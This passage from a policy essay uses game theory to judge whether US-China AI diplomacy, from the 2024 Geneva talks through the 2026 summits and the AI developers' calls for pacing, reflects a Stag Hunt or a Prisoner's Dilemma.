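Governments in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so a government in either game might make an offer and help pay for checks. These actions help rule out Deadlock, in which a government would rather race, more than they help distinguish the two games. How a government behaves once its rival has held back is better evidence of which game it is in, because that depends directly on whether it prefers joint restraint (R) to racing alone (T).

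Even then, the evidence can be ambiguous. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. That August the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the United States and Britain banning such tests, and neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again. Two countries in a Stag Hunt would behave this way, but fear of retaliation could have produced the same result in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because each country could easily detect the other's tests and resume its own.

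Cheating is just as hard to interpret. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma. But Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had stopped. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff described in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) how American intelligence used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that the American programme was continuing. If Soviet leaders believed those reports, they may have cheated out of fear, as a country in a Stag Hunt would.

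### Why an offer to stop proves little

A government would like its rival to stop whether it intends to race or to stop itself, so asking the rival to stop doesn't reveal which it intends. The game theorist Robert Aumann made the general argument in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), using a Stag Hunt in which R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0, giving an assurance threshold of 87.5%.

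Suppose the players can talk before they choose, and each promises to cooperate. A player who plans to defect gets 8 if the other believes the promise and cooperates, and 7 if the other defects, so that player will make the promise too. Since honest and dishonest players say the same thing, the listener learns nothing from the promise, even though both players would prefer to cooperate.

Aumann's argument works only if a player who defects gets more when the other cooperates (T) than when both defect (P). In Skyrms's version of the hunt, both payoffs are 3, so a hunter who plans to chase a hare has no reason to lie about it. In RAND's model of the AI race, T always exceeds P by k, the gain from racing. If k is 12, a country that plans to race gains 12 by persuading its rival to stop. This holds whether the shared danger is 5, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, or 20, which makes it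 a Stag Hunt.

People don't always follow this logic. The economist Gary Charness tested it in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), where one player sent the other a message about what it would do. Players cooperated much more often when the sender wrote the message before choosing a move than when the sender chose first. So a promise may well help two governments that have not made up their minds, but it helps less when it comes from a government whose companies are already building as fast as they can.

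An offer is more convincing if a cheater would lose more by making it than it could gain from the deception. A country that has stopped may lose little by letting inspectors into its data centres, but one that is secretly racing risks exposure. If a cheater would lose 15 on average from exposure and gain 12 from the deception, it would refuse to let the inspectors in. But an honest country might refuse too, because inspectors could learn how to disable its data centres.

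### Keeping humans in charge of weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

That November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments only reported this shared view in their own accounts of the meeting, though Perry World House describes it as a signed agreement.

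The United States had already adopted the policy of keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It would have followed this policy whatever China did, so its position was closer to Harmony than to cooperation. The statement was still useful because China had not publicly made the commitment before. But few leaders would want a computer to start a nuclear war for them, so the two governments' agreement on this point is poor evidence of whether either would give up a lead in AI.

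President Trump and Xi may have extended the idea when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope is unclear because Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The broader wording could restrict drones that choose their own targets, while the narrower wording might only require a person to order the attack.

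The Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. It does not mention a military agreement.

If both governments accept the broader version, that would be real cooperation. A country that kept humans involved might react more slowly than an enemy that did not, so S would be low, and each side would need some assurance about the other. But the agreement would limit how armies use AI while leaving companies free to build more powerful systems. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and, in the same interview, that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

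### Two national strategies

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 does not offer to hold back if China does. It addresses some of the dangers by directing officials to test frontier models for national security risks and support research on controlling AI, but it also directs them to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The verification it proposes is also one-sided. The plan suggests using features built into advanced chips to check that the chips have not ended up in rival countries, which would help enforce export controls but would not show China what American companies were doing.

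Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Trump also opposed global rules in Shenzhen, saying they could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Trump usually argues that regulation would let China overtake the United States, and that the country that leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). He compares a race only with the United States holding back alone, and leaves out the option of both countries holding back. A government would refuse to hold back alone in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, so his argument doesn't help to tell them apart.

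His opposition to global rules is better evidence, because such rules could bind China too. A government that refuses even to discuss them may rank T above R, or may prefer mutual racing over joint restraint, as in Deadlock. It might also want joint restraint but distrust any institution in which China has influence. Trump could clear this up by saying what he would do if China demonstrably slowed down, a question Vice President Vance left open.

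China published its own plan for global AI governance three days after the American one. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of September 2025 lists loss of control among the risks of AI, and Xi has repeatedly said that the technology must stay under human control.

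These statements suggest that Chinese leaders think c, the shared danger, is above zero, but they don't show that c is larger than k. Much of what China proposes, including wider access to technology and a larger say in the rules, would also help a country that is behind. China would benefit from almost any rule that slowed the leader, in either game. An offer to accept limits that also bound Chinese companies would be much more informative, especially if the limits came while those companies were catching up.

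China has regulated its own developers more than the United States has. Perry World House mentions official assessments that chatbots must pass and a compulsory register of algorithms. Complying takes Chinese companies time and money, so these rules are more than statements of intent. But they mostly concern what AI products output and how companies deploy them. They don't limit how powerful a model can be, so a government that wanted both political control and a lead in AI could adopt the same rules.

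### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time:

| Meeting | What it produced on AI | What a government that meant to race would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | An agreement to start new talks on AI safety | Nothing |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Little, because each government decides what to report |
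| Shenzhen, November | By Bessent's account, an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions | Little, because neither side has announced a way to check |

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the May agreement and quotes former American officials who favour the talks as a way for Washington to gain valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason to attend, but it would apply just as well to a government that intended to race.

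The Washington meeting produced more, with both governments announcing a dialogue on AI. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two announcements, which are otherwise similarly worded. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and calls the whole technology "super intelligence", so the American name doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating over AI that far exceeds human abilities.

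This close wording is a small step forward. Both governments said after the May meeting that they wanted stability, but Liu compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that the two governments meant different things by the word.

Neither side claimed a breakthrough on AI in September. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would not change the regulation of advanced AI. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he had agreed to the incident channel but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

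The incident channel could still provide useful evidence, because a government takes a risk when it reports an accident involving one of its own models. If China reported a failure that the United States had not noticed, and the United States later did the same, each would be cooperating in the narrow sense. That would suggest a Stag Hunt over safety information, or a repeated game in which each side values its reputation.

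For now it is hard to know what would count as using the channel properly. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A line of communication also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

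Bessent also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is closer to the earlier example in which sharing safety findings looked like a Stag Hunt, though general advice about testing is less sensitive than test results. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, and quotes him as saying that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

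His position makes sense if the United States faces one game over accident warnings and another over development. It could want China to warn it about accidents, and be willing to do the same in return, while preferring to race on development whatever China does. His position would also make sense if the US government would like joint restraint but thinks China would never agree to it. Nothing the two governments have published about the three meetings shows which explanation is right.

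Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations took place in September. Regular trade talks give officials a reason to keep meeting, but they also make it easier for a dispute over tariffs or chips to interrupt an exchange about safety. The leaders still met in Shenzhen even though the United States tightened its limits on chips that week.

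Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main unfinished business AsiaOne mentions is a set of tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce.

### What unofficial talks can add

Scientists have asked for much more than their governments have agreed to. In September 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice called for agreements on how countries would respond to an AI emergency, and for large funds for independent research on safety and verification.

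At their summits, the two governments have not taken up the idea of funding research on verification. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the outcomes of the September visit, and the one on AI covers the dialogue and the incident channel but includes no money for verification. A government in a Stag Hunt would gain far more from better tools for checking on its rival than the research would cost, so the omission is slight evidence against a Stag Hunt. The evidence is only slight because governments often neglect useful research and either one might be funding it in secret.

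People close to the Chinese government also speak in favour of cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September 2026 that there was "a growing need" for it. Former officials can float ideas that serving ones can't, and a government can disown what they say if it goes badly. That makes them useful for exploring an agreement, but their statements don't commit the government to anything.

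### What the developers say they want

Some people building frontier AI have said they would hold back if others did, and they have said it much more plainly than any government has. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei did so at Davos in January 2026, in the exchange described earlier.

If the two men meant what they said, they have Stag Hunt preferences. But neither had to give anything up to say it, and a company that planned to race would also be glad to see its competitors pause. Still, they had little to gain by lying, except perhaps to sound responsible, because the question was hypothetical and they had no realistic prospect of persuading every rival to stop.

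In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. This is similar to asking for spending on verification. It is better evidence than a conditional wish because working tools would make it harder for the signers' own employers to race in secret. But the signers are probably more worried than their colleagues.

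In an essay that September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also wanted the United States to keep its restrictions on advanced chips and slow China's progress. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed his call, according to the Axios article "AI leaders beg" (December 2026).

An American who fears being overtaken could see the chip restrictions as making a slowdown safe, because they would keep China from catching up quickly. To Beijing, the same proposal looks like a request to stay behind. China's foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to ABC News.

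Their reaction does not show that China would reject mutual restraint, because Amodei had not offered it on equal terms. A proposal that limited both countries' computing power, with inspections in both, would be a fairer test.

In November Amodei proposed American legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

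The American lead limits how long the United States can wait if China doesn't. Suppose the lead is six months, China doesn't wait, and each waiting period delays American progress by its full length. Two waits of 90 days, or three of 60, would use up the lead. The United States could therefore wait briefly without trusting China at all, but it could not keep doing so for long unless China slowed down too.

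David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could afford expensive assessments and tests more easily than a new company could. It also makes the plan weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do in a race, since the company might gain from the rules even if it saw little danger.

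### Whether companies speak for countries

Even if every American developer had Stag Hunt preferences, the United States might not. The companies compete mainly with one another, and an American law could restrain all of them without any help from China. A government can't restrain another country by passing a law, and it also has to consider how falling behind would affect its security.

This difference affects how much assurance each needs. In an earlier example, making defeat as bad as a catastrophe raised the threshold from 44% to 80%. A company that loses the AI race may lose customers or go bankrupt, while a government may fear its country will lose its independence. Even if the two agreed completely about the danger of AI, the company might be willing to pause at a level of trust far too low for the government.

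Conversely, a government that cares about its citizens might see a Stag Hunt where a company that cares only about its profits sees a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a catastrophe, the company can't lose more than its own value, while the government has far more to lose.

Companies' statements are more useful as evidence about the danger. Hassabis and Amodei see unreleased models and know how well their safety methods work, so when they say they would accept a pause that could cost them a great deal of money, a government has some reason to raise its estimate of c. Its leaders decide whether to do so. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. If he believes what he says, American policy can follow from a low estimate of the danger even while the companies' estimates imply a Stag Hunt.
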